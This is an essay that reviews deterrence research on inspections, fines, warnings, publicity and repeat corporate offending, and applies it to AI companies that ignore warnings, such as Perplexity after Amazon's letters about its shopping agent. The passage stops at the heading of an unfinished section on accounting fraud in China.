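# Why AI deployers ignore repeated warnings, and what deterrence research suggests

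## How deterrence is supposed to work, and why a firm might ignore a warning

Deterrence means preventing conduct by making its expected consequences worse. Governments use it to keep companies within the rules on pollution, workplace safety, tax and finance, and increasingly on artificial intelligence. It does not always work. Amazon warned Perplexity, an AI search company, five times to keep its shopping agent (a program that browses and buys on a customer's behalf) out of Amazon's online store, but Perplexity carried on. Economists, lawyers and criminologists have offered different reasons why a firm might do that. The reason matters in practice because a bigger fine won't help if nobody senior has read the warning.

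Like many AI companies, Perplexity was both the developer that built the agent and the deployer that offered it to the public. A warning is any message, received before a penalty, that some conduct should stop. Regulators, courts, private firms, researchers and a company's own employees all send warnings, but most of these senders have no power to punish. Amazon, for example, could sue Perplexity or try to block its agent, but could not impose a fine.

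Researchers describe a sanction by its certainty (how likely it is), its severity (how large it is) and its speed (how soon it follows the conduct). They call its effect on the firm that receives it specific deterrence, and its effect on other firms that learn of it general deterrence. A fine can have one effect without the other. For example, it can lead competitors to change their plans even if the firm that pays it does not.

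### Becker's model

The standard account of deterrence comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. Write Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment in money, p for the probability of conviction, and U for the value the offender places on a given sum. Then:

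EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

The offender keeps the income Y either way and receives the punishment f with probability p. A risk-neutral offender values a gamble at its average payoff, which here is Y − pf. If not offending is worth nothing, a risk-neutral firm offends whenever Y is larger than pf.

Becker's equation has no term for delay. But a firm can put its money to use in the meantime, so a distant fine weighs less than an immediate one, and the usual way to allow for this is to discount. With a yearly discount rate r and a wait of t years, the firm goes ahead when:

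Y > pf / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a launch is worth $50 million to a deployer today, the fine for it is $100 million, and the deployer's discount rate is 15%. Whether a sensible firm would launch depends almost entirely on how likely the fine is and when it comes.

| Chance of a fine | Delay | Fine | Expected cost today | Decision on a $50 million launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 years | $100 million | $15 million | Go ahead |
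| 20% | 6 months | $100 million | $19 million | Go ahead |
| 60% | 2 years | $100 million | $45 million | Go ahead |
| 60% | 6 months | $100 million | $56 million | Hold back |
| 20% | 2 years | $331 million | $50 million | Break even |

The firm launches in the first row but not in the fourth, although the fine is the same. Most of the difference comes from the greater certainty of punishment. Speed alone adds less than $4 million, but without it the firm facing a 60% chance would still launch. To get the same result from severity alone, a legislator would have to more than triple the fine. That may be impossible, because statutes usually cap fines and some firms are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay a large court-imposed penalty.

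The example assumes that the firm keeps the whole $50 million, but a regulator who acts within six months may also force the product off the market and reduce that gain. The example also omits competition between AI labs, which gives the firm a reason not to wait, since it may lose the launch's value to a rival.

In this model, a warning costs the firm nothing and matters only if it changes the firm's estimate of how likely, how large or how near the penalty is. If a letter raises the estimated chance of a fine from 20% to 30%, with the fine still two years off, the expected cost rises from $15 million to about $23 million and the firm still launches. So it isn't especially puzzling when a profit-seeking firm ignores a letter. A fifth letter may even lower the firm's estimate if the threat of enforcement is no more credible than it was for the first four.

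In Becker's equation, the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment only if offenders like risk, though judges have long held that it does so in general. An equal percentage rise in either has the same effect on risk-neutral offenders, and the size of the punishment matters more to those who dislike risk. Because catching offenders costs money, Becker concluded that a state facing risk-neutral offenders would do best to catch very few of them and punish those few extremely harshly.

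The evidence does not fit that advice well. *How to Punish a Corporation*, a summary of behavioural research, concludes that the certainty of punishment matters much more than its severity, and that punishment may not deter at all until certainty passes some threshold. Much of that research is about street crime, however, and companies may respond differently. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations, all nursing homes, and compared their answers with their compliance records. Executives who thought detection likely complied somewhat better, but the perceived certainty and severity of the sanction itself did not explain compliance. Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, followed Australian homes over time and again found partial support for an effect of perceived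 detection.

That result is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because by the time a company receives a warning, someone has already detected the problem. The company may still doubt that a sanction will follow, and the nursing-home interviews gave no support for the idea that the likelihood of a sanction deters executives. But nursing-home regulators could threaten only a narrow range of sanctions, so it would be rash to conclude that executives never care about sanctions.

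### Five reasons to carry on

A firm may ignore a warning because it has already weighed the expected penalty against the gain and decided to launch anyway, like Becker's offender in the table. People can behave this way. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of being caught went up. For a company, the best evidence would be a forecast of the fine, or a reserve for it, made before the launch. Without that, one can look at how the firm responds when the expected penalty changes. A firm that is weighing the penalty against the gain should stop once the penalty is larger, and ignore any increase that leaves it below the gain. But a much larger fine also gets the attention of executives who had never looked at the matter, so a change of conduct after a big fine doesn't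 prove that anybody had done the calculation beforehand.

A firm may also ignore a warning because it thinks the warning is wrong about the law. The firm may be right, since a private company's letter is only one side's opinion. Honest legal disagreement looks much like defiance from the outside, but a firm that sincerely disagrees should answer with an argument, seek a ruling, and obey if it loses. Obeying is the most informative of these signs. If a ruling carried no financial penalty and no prospect of one, a firm that had treated penalties as a business expense would have no reason to change, while one that had sincerely misread the law would.

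Another possibility is that the warning never reached anyone who could act on it. Complaints go to support desks, letters go to outside counsel, and an engineer's memo stops with the engineer's manager. Becker's model treats the probability of punishment, p, as a single number, but a company's conduct depends on what its decision-maker believes that probability to be. *How to Punish a Corporation* reports that would-be offenders largely underestimate their chances of getting caught and punished. Testing this explanation requires evidence of who read the message and when, which is hard to get. If the same warning changes the company's conduct once it reaches the chief executive, with no change in the penalty, then the problem was where the warning had been sent. This is a reasonable explanation for one ignored letter, but a much weaker one after a lawsuit or at a company of thirty people.

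The people who make a company's decisions may also have different interests from the company, which pays the fine. Reuter makes this case about competition law in *EU Corporate Fines Hit the Wrong and Fail their Purpose*. The European Commission can fine companies for forming cartels but cannot fine their managers. Shareholders bear the cost, and in most EU countries the company cannot recover the fine from the managers responsible. Reuter cites Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition. In 2015 it doubted that even drastic increases in fines would deter many more cartels, and it pointed out that a sales employee can profit from a cartel that senior management knows nothing about.

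Reuter, a corporate lawyer, argues that such fines violate shareholders' rights, but he overstates the point. Shareholders have some protection because boards can dismiss managers or cut their pay, and a fine gives boards a reason to do so. The argument also fits some AI companies better than others. At a start-up whose founders own much of the stock, a fine on the company falls largely on the people who chose to ignore the warning. At a large public company, a product manager with a launch bonus may have a strong incentive to go ahead despite the warning. One could test this explanation by looking at what the managers' pay rewarded, and at whether the threat of personal liability changed conduct where a comparable corporate fine had not.

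The remaining explanation is the most ambitious one. Some firms carry on because they expect to change the law.

### Growing first and changing the law later

Barry and Pollman (2016) named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. A regulatory entrepreneur is a company that enters a business knowing that the law is an obstacle or is unclear, and plans from the start to get it changed. Companies have long lobbied, but mostly to protect businesses that were already legal and profitable, as carmakers did when they fought emissions rules. Uber, by contrast, built a taxi dispatch service in cities where taxis needed very scarce licences, and worked to change the rules while it operated.

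The company first enters the market without asking permission, relying on a gray area in the law. If there isn't one, Barry and Pollman observe that a motivated entrepreneur can often create one by arguing that the officials who wrote a broad rule could not have had in mind a business model that did not yet exist. The company then tries to grow "too big to ban" before regulators respond. When they do respond, it mobilizes its customers politically.

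When New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on Uber in 2015, for example, the company offered free rides to people willing to protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a twenty-five-minute wait under the mayor's plan and then sent them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 e-mails in five days and dropped the plan, at least for a time.

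Businesses that try to change the law sometimes fail. ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on an unsuccessful ballot measure that would have legalised marijuana and given the group's backers exclusive growing rights. The music-sharing company Napster went bankrupt after it gave up trying to comply with a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending. But a company can also succeed without a formal change in the law. Barry and Pollman note that a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the law is as good for the company as an amendment.

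In Becker's terms, such a firm expects to lower the probability of a sanction in the time between the warning and the sanction. This makes delay worth far more to the firm than discounting alone would suggest. In the example of the $50 million launch, a regulator might have a 60% chance of imposing the fine in month six, but only a 20% chance two years and several million users later. The expected cost would then fall from $56 million to $15 million. If the chance had stayed at 60%, the longer wait would have cut it only to $45 million.

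If a firm is a regulatory entrepreneur, its plan to change the law should predate the warning. Tesla's founders, for instance, decided from the beginning to sell cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited, and the company told investors when it went public that it would have to persuade regulators. After a warning, a regulatory entrepreneur would probably expand faster and spend more on lobbying and on rallying users. A firm that had merely counted the penalty as a business expense would pay it and not spend the money on lobbying. A firm that was sure of its legal position would have less need of a new law, though it might lobby anyway in case it was wrong.

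The idea applies readily to AI. Barry and Pollman counted Google's self-driving cars as an example, because the business could not succeed in the long run unless states allowed the cars on their roads. They also stressed that the label belongs to a line of business, so a large company whose main product is perfectly legal can still be a regulatory entrepreneur in another line. Some AI products seem poorly suited to the strategy, because it needs customers who will lobby officials on the company's behalf, and a company that sells mostly to police forces has few such customers.

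### A fine that made parents later

A penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage, as a fine for late pick-ups did at a group of Israeli day-care centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres in Haifa for twenty weeks in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the child. The contract did not mention any consequence for lateness. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

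Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. While it was in force they averaged 16.4, though the rise took a few weeks to level off. In the four weeks after the fine ended they averaged 18.7, so removing it did not bring the old habits back. At the centres without a fine, late pick-ups fell slightly over the same months, from 10 a week to a little over 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is about information. Before the fine, the contract specified no penalty for lateness, so parents who came late too often might have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine gave them reason to think that the owner would do nothing worse than charge 10 shekels, and they still thought so after it was removed. The second explanation is about social norms. Before the fine, the teacher who stayed late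 was doing parents a favour, which they felt they should not abuse. The fine turned this favour into a service with a posted price, which they felt free to buy as often as they liked.

The day-care findings may apply only partly to companies. The fine was tiny. A baby-sitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine for running a red light was 1,000 shekels. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote found that fines do deter that offence, and Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would have brought parents in on time. Detection was also certain, which it seldom is in corporate enforcement, and the sample was ten centres in one part of one city. Companies also don't feel embarrassed about keeping a teacher late, though the people who run them may.

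*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports more mixed results from an experiment in which people were paid in advance for a task. Those who failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Adding a fine, payable to the partner, did not change average performance, but people who cared about others performed worse and self-interested people performed better. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the performance of those who cared about others improved, presumably because they could no longer see the fine as compensation for the harm. Fines for breaking regulations usually go to the state, so they should look more like punishment than the day-care fine did, whereas a settlement paid to the complainant looks much more like a price.

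For AI companies, the information explanation is probably the one to worry about. It doesn't depend on guilt or favours, only on a firm being unsure how far a regulator will go and learning from what the regulator does. A firm that receives a small first fine, and sees no heavier penalty beyond it, learns to expect nothing worse. It would learn something different if the fine were one step on an enforcement pyramid, an ordered set of responses that runs from advice at the base to loss of licence at the top.

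There is some sign of the effect among real companies. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, studied wastewater from large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. When sanctions against a plant were very rare, larger sanctions were associated with more pollution from that plant. When sanctions against similar plants were very small, more frequent sanctions were also associated with more pollution. Where enforcement was strong, more enforcement was associated with less pollution, and certainty mattered more than severity. The researchers suggest that weak penalties may annoy managers who would otherwise have complied willingly, or may lead managers to believe the danger has passed once the regulator has fined someone else.

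This evidence is only suggestive. The pattern appeared in just one of the three statistical models, and the other two showed no effect of enforcement in either direction. The plants were also unusually compliant, discharging on average less than a third of what their permits allowed, so they had a lot of goodwill that a clumsy fine could damage. An AI company that has already ignored several warnings probably has less goodwill to lose.

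## What studies of inspections, fines and publicity found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) was the first systematic review of whether enforcement deters corporate crime. It was written for the Campbell Collaboration, which produces reviews of research on social policy. Most legal measures had no clear average effect on companies. Inspections seemed to work in some kinds of study but not in others. There were too few studies of the category that includes warning letters to calculate a usable average.

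### Two attempts to combine the evidence

Simpson and colleagues ran 69 search terms through 41 databases and other sources. A study qualified if it tested a legal or administrative measure, counted some kind of corporate misconduct, and compared firms or periods with more and less of the measure. It also had to be in English and date from before 2012. The reviewers accepted almost any method, from laboratory experiments and surveys about hypothetical offences to statistics on real pollution. They found 265 eligible studies, but many did not report enough to calculate an effect, and the reviewers summarised 106.

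They sorted the measures into six categories: laws, punitive sanctions (such as fines and prosecutions), non-punitive actions (such as warning letters and cease-and-desist orders), regulatory policies, combinations of measures, and a small group of others.

"Regulatory policy" covers only an agency's strictness and its ordinary efforts to discover violations, such as the number of inspections it makes and the money and staff it has. A finding that regulatory policy works is therefore mostly a finding about inspection and detection.

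The reviewers used "multiple treatments" for any study that combined several measures in a way that made their effects inseparable. One of their examples is a survey score that adds up how likely managers think prosecution and inspection are. Such a score doesn't test what happens when an agency tries a planned combination of measures on real companies.

The reviewers expressed each result in one of two ways. Where a study compared two groups, they took the difference in average offending and divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much firms vary. Where a study related the amount of enforcement to the amount of offending, they used a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. In both cases a positive number means less offending. They also kept studies that looked at one point in time apart from those that followed firms over several years. These are the averages for companies:

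| Measure | Kind of result | Results combined | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Difference, one point in time | 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, one point in time | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | Difference, one point in time | 5 | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Punitive sanctions | Correlation, over time | 2 | −0.05 | −0.12 to 0.01 |
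| Regulatory policy | Difference, one point in time | 8 | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation, one point in time | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Difference, over time | 2 | 0.48 | −0.39 to 1.35 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation, over time | 4 | −0.17 | −0.61 to 0.27 |
| Multiple treatments | Correlation, one point in time | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

Only two of the nine averages are statistically significant. The 0.87 for regulatory policy is large. If offending follows a bell curve, the average company under heavier regulation offended less than about four fifths of those under lighter regulation. But the 18 correlational studies of the same measure show a slight association in the opposite direction. The effect of multiple treatments is more consistent but much smaller, with a correlation of 0.11 that accounts for just over 1% of the variation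 in offending.

Simpson and colleagues wrote in their conclusions that regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies, which contradicts the 0.87 in their own results. Two years later, largely the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a new analysis of 80 effects from 58 studies. *What Works?* reported that regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant deterrent effect on companies, though not in every type of study. The team again found that multiple treatments had a consistent effect on both individuals and companies, and concluded that a mixture of interventions would probably work best. They may be right, but survey scores that blend several threats are weak evidence for that conclusion.

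CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department rating based on the 2014 review, classes these strategies as "Ineffective" against corporate crime. For regulatory policy, the rating relies on the 18 correlational studies and leaves out the eight group comparisons that found a large effect, and it omits the studies of multiple treatments altogether. "Unproven" would have been fairer, because some of the confidence intervals are wide.

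### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from weak research. Simpson and colleagues found stronger deterrence in non-experimental studies, in studies of punishment that did not control for other influences, and in nearly every group of older studies. Deterrence also looked stronger when researchers asked people about their own conduct than when they used official records. This suggests the true effects are smaller than the averages.

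Another flaw biases results in the opposite direction. Regulators tend to inspect firms they already suspect, so inspections and violations occur together even if inspections work. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, found this problem in a study of American paper mills. More inspections were associated with more violations until they corrected for how regulators choose which mills to inspect. After the correction, mills inspected more often in the past year had fewer violations.

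Simpson and colleagues suggested that the negative correlations might arise because, beyond some point, more regulatory action provokes companies into defiance, though they called this conjecture. Some companies surely are defiant, but the same correlations would appear if regulators visited the worst firms most often.

"Corporate crime" is also a broad category, ranging from failing to file a report to price-fixing, and a measure that stops one may have no effect on the other. Rorie, Alper and colleagues used their own deterrence data to argue that combining studies statistically is problematic when researchers don't agree on what they are studying (*Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, 2018).

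In *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned an update that would add studies from 2012 to 2018 and be reported by August 2021. The update does not seem to have appeared. 3ie, an organisation that maps evaluation research, lists it as ongoing, with only the protocol available. In a handbook chapter, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Rorie and Schell-Busey (2021) concluded that new laws alone don't work, and that financial penalties seem to work only in the short term and only when they are very high.

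Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) found the 2016 conclusions credible within the limits of the data. Braithwaite has a stake in the question, since he developed responsive regulation, the approach that Schell-Busey and colleagues cited in support of mixing measures. But he also made a useful objection to how the reviews measure success. Policymakers care more about deaths and injuries than about compliance with safety law for its own sake, so the evidence should also include studies of injuries. Some of the best evidence on inspections comes from such studies.

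### What an inspection changes

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. The random selection let researchers avoid the bias that arises when regulators visit the worst firms. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 uninspected firms. They matched each inspected firm with one in the same industry and part of the state, choosing the closest in size when there were several.

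The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and require better record-keeping, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even when the workplace has become safer. In the compensation data, inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison group. The improvement lasted at least five years. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the chance of staying in business.

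Levine (2012), presenting the findings to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, slightly overstated the study's rigour by calling it a randomised controlled trial and the "gold standard" of evaluation. Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it had picked from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". Its appraisal also found that the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the result is still fairly convincing.

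The study covers only small, single-site firms, and it measures how an inspection affects the inspected firm. It doesn't show how many other firms became safer because they feared a visit, or that fear caused the improvement in the inspected firms. An inspector may have pointed out a hazard that the owner had missed. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, so many owners had good reason to fix the problem once they knew about it. By contrast, an AI company that has to withdraw a popular feature loses money by complying.

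More inspections had much less effect in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment with the state's environmental regulator. The regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Inspectors cited these plants for violations far more often, but the regulator was no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them, and the plants complied only slightly better than before.

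The regulator had been quite good at choosing which plants to inspect. Under its usual system, half the plants received less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. It kept its costly penalties largely for extreme polluters, and random visits seldom reached them. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from a model of how the regulator and the plants behave, because the experiment changed both the number of visits and the way they were chosen.

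The two studies can be reconciled by considering what firms learned from a visit. A Californian firm that had not been inspected for years could learn something from a single visit, and gained financially from acting on it. A plant in Gujarat that modestly exceeded its limit learned from an extra visit that the regulator would record the violation and do nothing more. A company that keeps receiving letters is in a similar position to the Gujarat plant. The regulator already knows about the violation, and another finding changes little unless a penalty may follow.

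*When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that American paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections, and more to other enforcement actions, than other mills did. If that holds outside the paper industry, routine inspections would be a poor way to influence the largest AI developers.

### What other firms learn from a fine

Most of a fine's deterrent effect may be on firms other than the one fined. Shimshack and Ward studied records from 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit that limited its discharge of two common water pollutants and reported its own emissions every month. The researchers examined how the chance of a violation changed after a regulator fined any mill in the same state.

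It fell by about 64% in the following year, and was still about 27% lower the year after that. Neighbouring mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the mill that was. Including the extra effect on the fined mill raised the overall reduction only to 67%, and that extra effect was not statistically significant. In this industry, then, nearly all of the reduction came from general deterrence, so studies that look only at the fined company would have missed most of it.

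Mills were fined 24 times, for an average of $48,000. Spread over the 423 recorded violations, that is about $2,700 per violation. In Becker's model, a penalty that small should hardly matter to a paper mill. Shimshack and Ward point out that a fine may also bring bad publicity and worse relations with the regulator. They argue that mills were unsure how tough their regulator was, and took a fine on a neighbour as evidence of what could happen to them.

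They estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced the chance of a violation by only 0.11%, so doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%. Whether there had been a recent fine mattered far more than its size. This fits the view that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and it suggests that a regulator who has never fined anyone has much to gain from starting.

There are reasons to be cautious about the 64% figure. Eight of the 23 authorities in the sample issued all 24 fines. The average authority recorded about two violations a year, so a fall of two thirds means one or two fewer, although the authorities that issued fines may well have started with more. Regulators also don't issue fines at random. If a state became stricter in several ways at once, some of the drop attributed to the fine may have come from the other changes. And the mills reported their own violations,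 so they might have responded to a fine by hiding pollution instead of reducing it. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing months with and without an inspector present, and found no sign of cheating. They noted that employees who falsified reports could go to prison.

The result also fits poorly with Earnhart and Friesen's tentative evidence from chemical plants that weak penalties can backfire. The evidence from the mills is probably the better guide, but fines were not randomly assigned in either study.

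### Publicity without a larger fine

Other firms can learn from a penalty only if they hear about it. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) tested how much the publicity itself matters. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about serious violators whose penalties passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Facilities with penalties just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, except that OSHA issued press releases only about those above. Johnson compared what happened around the two groups to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

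*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that after a press release about one company's penalty, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. An ordinary inspection has a smaller effect, leading to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same site. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the improvement from a single press release.

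Companies improved where unions were strong and did not improve at all where unions were weak, so shame may not explain the effect. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage to demand safer conditions, and employers act before those demands become expensive. Coverage by local news outlets strengthened the effect, so press releases seem to work when they reach people who can put pressure on the company.

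That condition makes it hard to predict how publicity would affect an AI company. The people the company harms are often users or strangers, who have much less leverage over it than a union has over a factory. Its engineers might have more because they are hard to replace, but they may not object to the conduct. A factory fined $45,000 might otherwise never appear in the press, whereas a well-known AI company appears there constantly, so one more critical story probably adds little. Large customers and investors may be the nearest equivalent to the unions in Johnson's study, if they can take their money elsewhere.

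### Notices that no penalty follows

The best evidence in these studies on warnings themselves also comes from the paper mills. Regulators took 44 formal steps short of a fine, mostly administrative orders, official notices of noncompliance and settlements (consent orders). Shimshack and Ward found no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills in the state. This did not surprise them, since these steps cost a mill no money directly. With only 44 cases, they could have missed a modest effect, but the estimates did not point consistently in one direction.

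The Gujarat results suggest the same, because inspectors there issued many more citations and the plants barely responded. The Campbell review had a category for warning letters and cease-and-desist orders but found too few studies to report a result, which is surprising given how often companies and regulators send such letters.

Warnings may still be useful. A regulator may need to send one before it can lawfully impose a fine, and a mill may take a notice more seriously in a state that has recently fined someone. Shimshack and Ward's results are for notices on average, not specifically for those from regulators with a record of following through.

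### Conditions that AI regulators lack

These studies were possible because someone could count the violations. Paper mills measured their discharges and compared them with the limits in their permits, and Shimshack and Ward had almost 33,000 monthly observations. There is no equivalent figure for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Complaints may rise because the product has become worse or because it has gained users. If a fine cut the true number of violations by two thirds, the regulator and the company's competitors might not notice. Some AI conduct is easier to count, such as crashes involving driverless cars or visits by a crawler (a program that collects web pages) to a site that has refused it. Evidence from mills and factories should apply best to those cases.

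The mills and factories also had inspectors. The law required pollution authorities to visit every large mill at least once a year, and the visits helped keep the mills' own reports honest. Few AI companies receive anything like a routine inspection. Their regulators usually hear about a problem from a complaint, a researcher or a journalist, often after the product is widely used. An inspector can spot an unguarded machine in an afternoon but may need weeks of access to find a fault in a model, so the Californian study is not evidence that inspecting AI companies would cut harm by 9%. Self-reporting could fill some of the gap, but the mills reported under the threat of inspection and of prison for lying. An AI company that reports voluntarily is under much less pressure to report everything.

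Settled standards may be the most important of the missing conditions, because the effect of a fine on other firms seems to depend on them. When a regulator fined one paper mill, the mill down the river knew that it had the same kind of permit and the same regulator. AI companies answer to many regulators and often disagree with them about which law applies to a product. A company that hears of a competitor's fine can tell itself that the other product was different or that the ruling won't survive an appeal. The few leading AI developers watch one another closely, so news of a penalty should travel faster among them than it did among paper mills, but whether they would change their own products depends on whether they think the same rule covers them.

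## What happens to companies that offend again

Some companies offend again after paying a fine, even though they can't easily tell themselves that the rule doesn't apply to them. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) studied publicly traded companies that US prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018. They called a company a repeat offender if it faced more than one prosecution in that time, whatever the offence, and they counted settlements as prosecutions. Of the 272 companies, 51 (19%) were repeat offenders, and they accounted for 127 of the 348 cases (36%).

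### Bigger companies, relatively smaller fines

Repeat offenders paid about twice as much as other companies in dollars, but far less in proportion to their size:

| | One-time offenders | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 221 | 51 |
| Average fine | $122 million | $256 million |
| Fine as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Fine as a share of yearly revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Fine as a share of market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

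Lund and Sarin found that second and later fines were bigger in dollars than first fines but smaller relative to the company's size. They suspect that the largest companies treat such fines as a cost of doing business. HSBC paid $1.9 billion in 2012 for helping drug cartels launder money. It later paid $110 million over currency fraud and, in 2019, $192 million for helping American clients evade tax. Proportionate fines may not be feasible, since a fine of 16% of Volkswagen's assets would have come to $81 billion.

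Company size alone could explain the whole pattern in the table, so the table doesn't show that small fines cause companies to offend again. A company with 200,000 employees has many more people who might break the law than one with 2,000, so it would probably face more prosecutions whatever the fine. If fines don't grow in proportion to company size, the biggest companies will also pay the smallest percentages. A better test would compare companies of similar size that paid different fines. A few tiny companies with ruinous fines could also have raised the average percentage for one-time offenders.

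Repeat offending also seemed to be growing. Companies with an earlier case accounted for 7% of prosecutions in 2010, 28% in 2011 and 50% in 2015. But 348 cases over eighteen years is only about 19 a year, so the first jump may represent about four cases. Barclays, J.P. Morgan, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS all had earlier cases and faced another in 2015. Prosecutors took much more interest in banks after the financial crisis, which could explain a good part of the rise.

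### What complaint counts measure

The US government does not estimate how much corporate crime there is, so Lund and Sarin used three substitutes. The first was the reports that banks must file when they suspect a crime, limited to those about the bank's own insiders. These rose between 2012 and 2019 at every agency that receives them. The second was consumer complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which rose from late 2014 to 2019 for every product except mortgages. The third was whistleblowers' tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which rose in nearly every year from 2011 to 2018.

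Lund and Sarin accept that some of the increase may have come from people becoming more willing to report, but they doubt that this explains all of it. Both the complaints database and the whistleblower programme were new, and a successful whistleblower can collect 10% to 30% of a large recovery. But Lund and Sarin argue that if consumers were only getting used to the database, complaints about mortgages should have risen too, and these fell after mid-2016. Complaints that ended with the company giving the customer some relief also became more common.

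Neither reply is very strong. Mortgage complaints may have fallen because fewer borrowers were behind on their payments, as Lund and Sarin acknowledge. And when more people complain, the number of valid complaints will rise too.

One of Lund and Sarin's own examples supports the objection. Complaints about Wells Fargo's credit cards nearly doubled in the last three months of 2016 compared with a year earlier, an increase they connect to the bank's fake-accounts scandal. But they say the bank opened the fake accounts between 2011 and 2015. Its chief executive testified about them to the Senate in September 2016, just before the surge. Customers seem to have complained when the scandal was in the news, after much of the misconduct had happened. A regulator that counts complaints about a chatbot should likewise expect them to rise whenever the chatbot gets bad press.

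### Following the same companies for years

*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that each covered at least five years of corporate offending. A small group of companies usually committed a large share of the offences. Among 567 Dutch companies handling dangerous chemicals, 11% committed a third of the violations inspectors found between 2007 and 2021. In a study of 3,385 large American companies between 1996 and 2013, nearly 85% never or almost never offended. Only 2.9% offended often, and even that group offended less over time.

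A past offence can predict future offending even if punishment works. Kluin and colleagues describe a study of workplace safety by Simpson and Schell in which companies with earlier violations went on to have more violations than other companies. But Simpson and Schell also followed the companies over time and found that the companies had fewer violations in later years. A company with a bad record may improve and still be worse than its competitors. Punishment would therefore seem to have failed if a study compared companies with one another, but might seem to have worked if it compared each company with its own past.

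The review also gives some support to the doubts about Lund and Sarin's comparison. Companies with more facilities had more violations in total but fewer per facility. Inspectors often return to sites where they found something serious, so a count of repeat offences partly reflects how often the regulator inspected.

Kluin and colleagues found mixed results on deterrence. Some studies linked tougher laws or criminal penalties to less reoffending, while others found that sanctions made little difference. One of the more favourable studies, by Simpson and Koper (1992), followed 38 American corporations that had faced serious antitrust charges between 1928 and 1981. It measured how past penalties, changes in the law and business conditions affected the risk of another offence. Guilty verdicts and Congress's decision to turn antitrust crimes from misdemeanours into felonies both seemed to reduce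 that risk, but neither result was robust. Industry characteristics mattered much more than the risk or consequences of punishment.

Price-fixing may be a special case, because it is easier in some industries than in others, but the finding is probably somewhat relevant to AI. If companies release products too early because they fear a competitor will do so first, fining one company leaves all of them under the same pressure, including the one that was fined.

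### Accounting fraud in China

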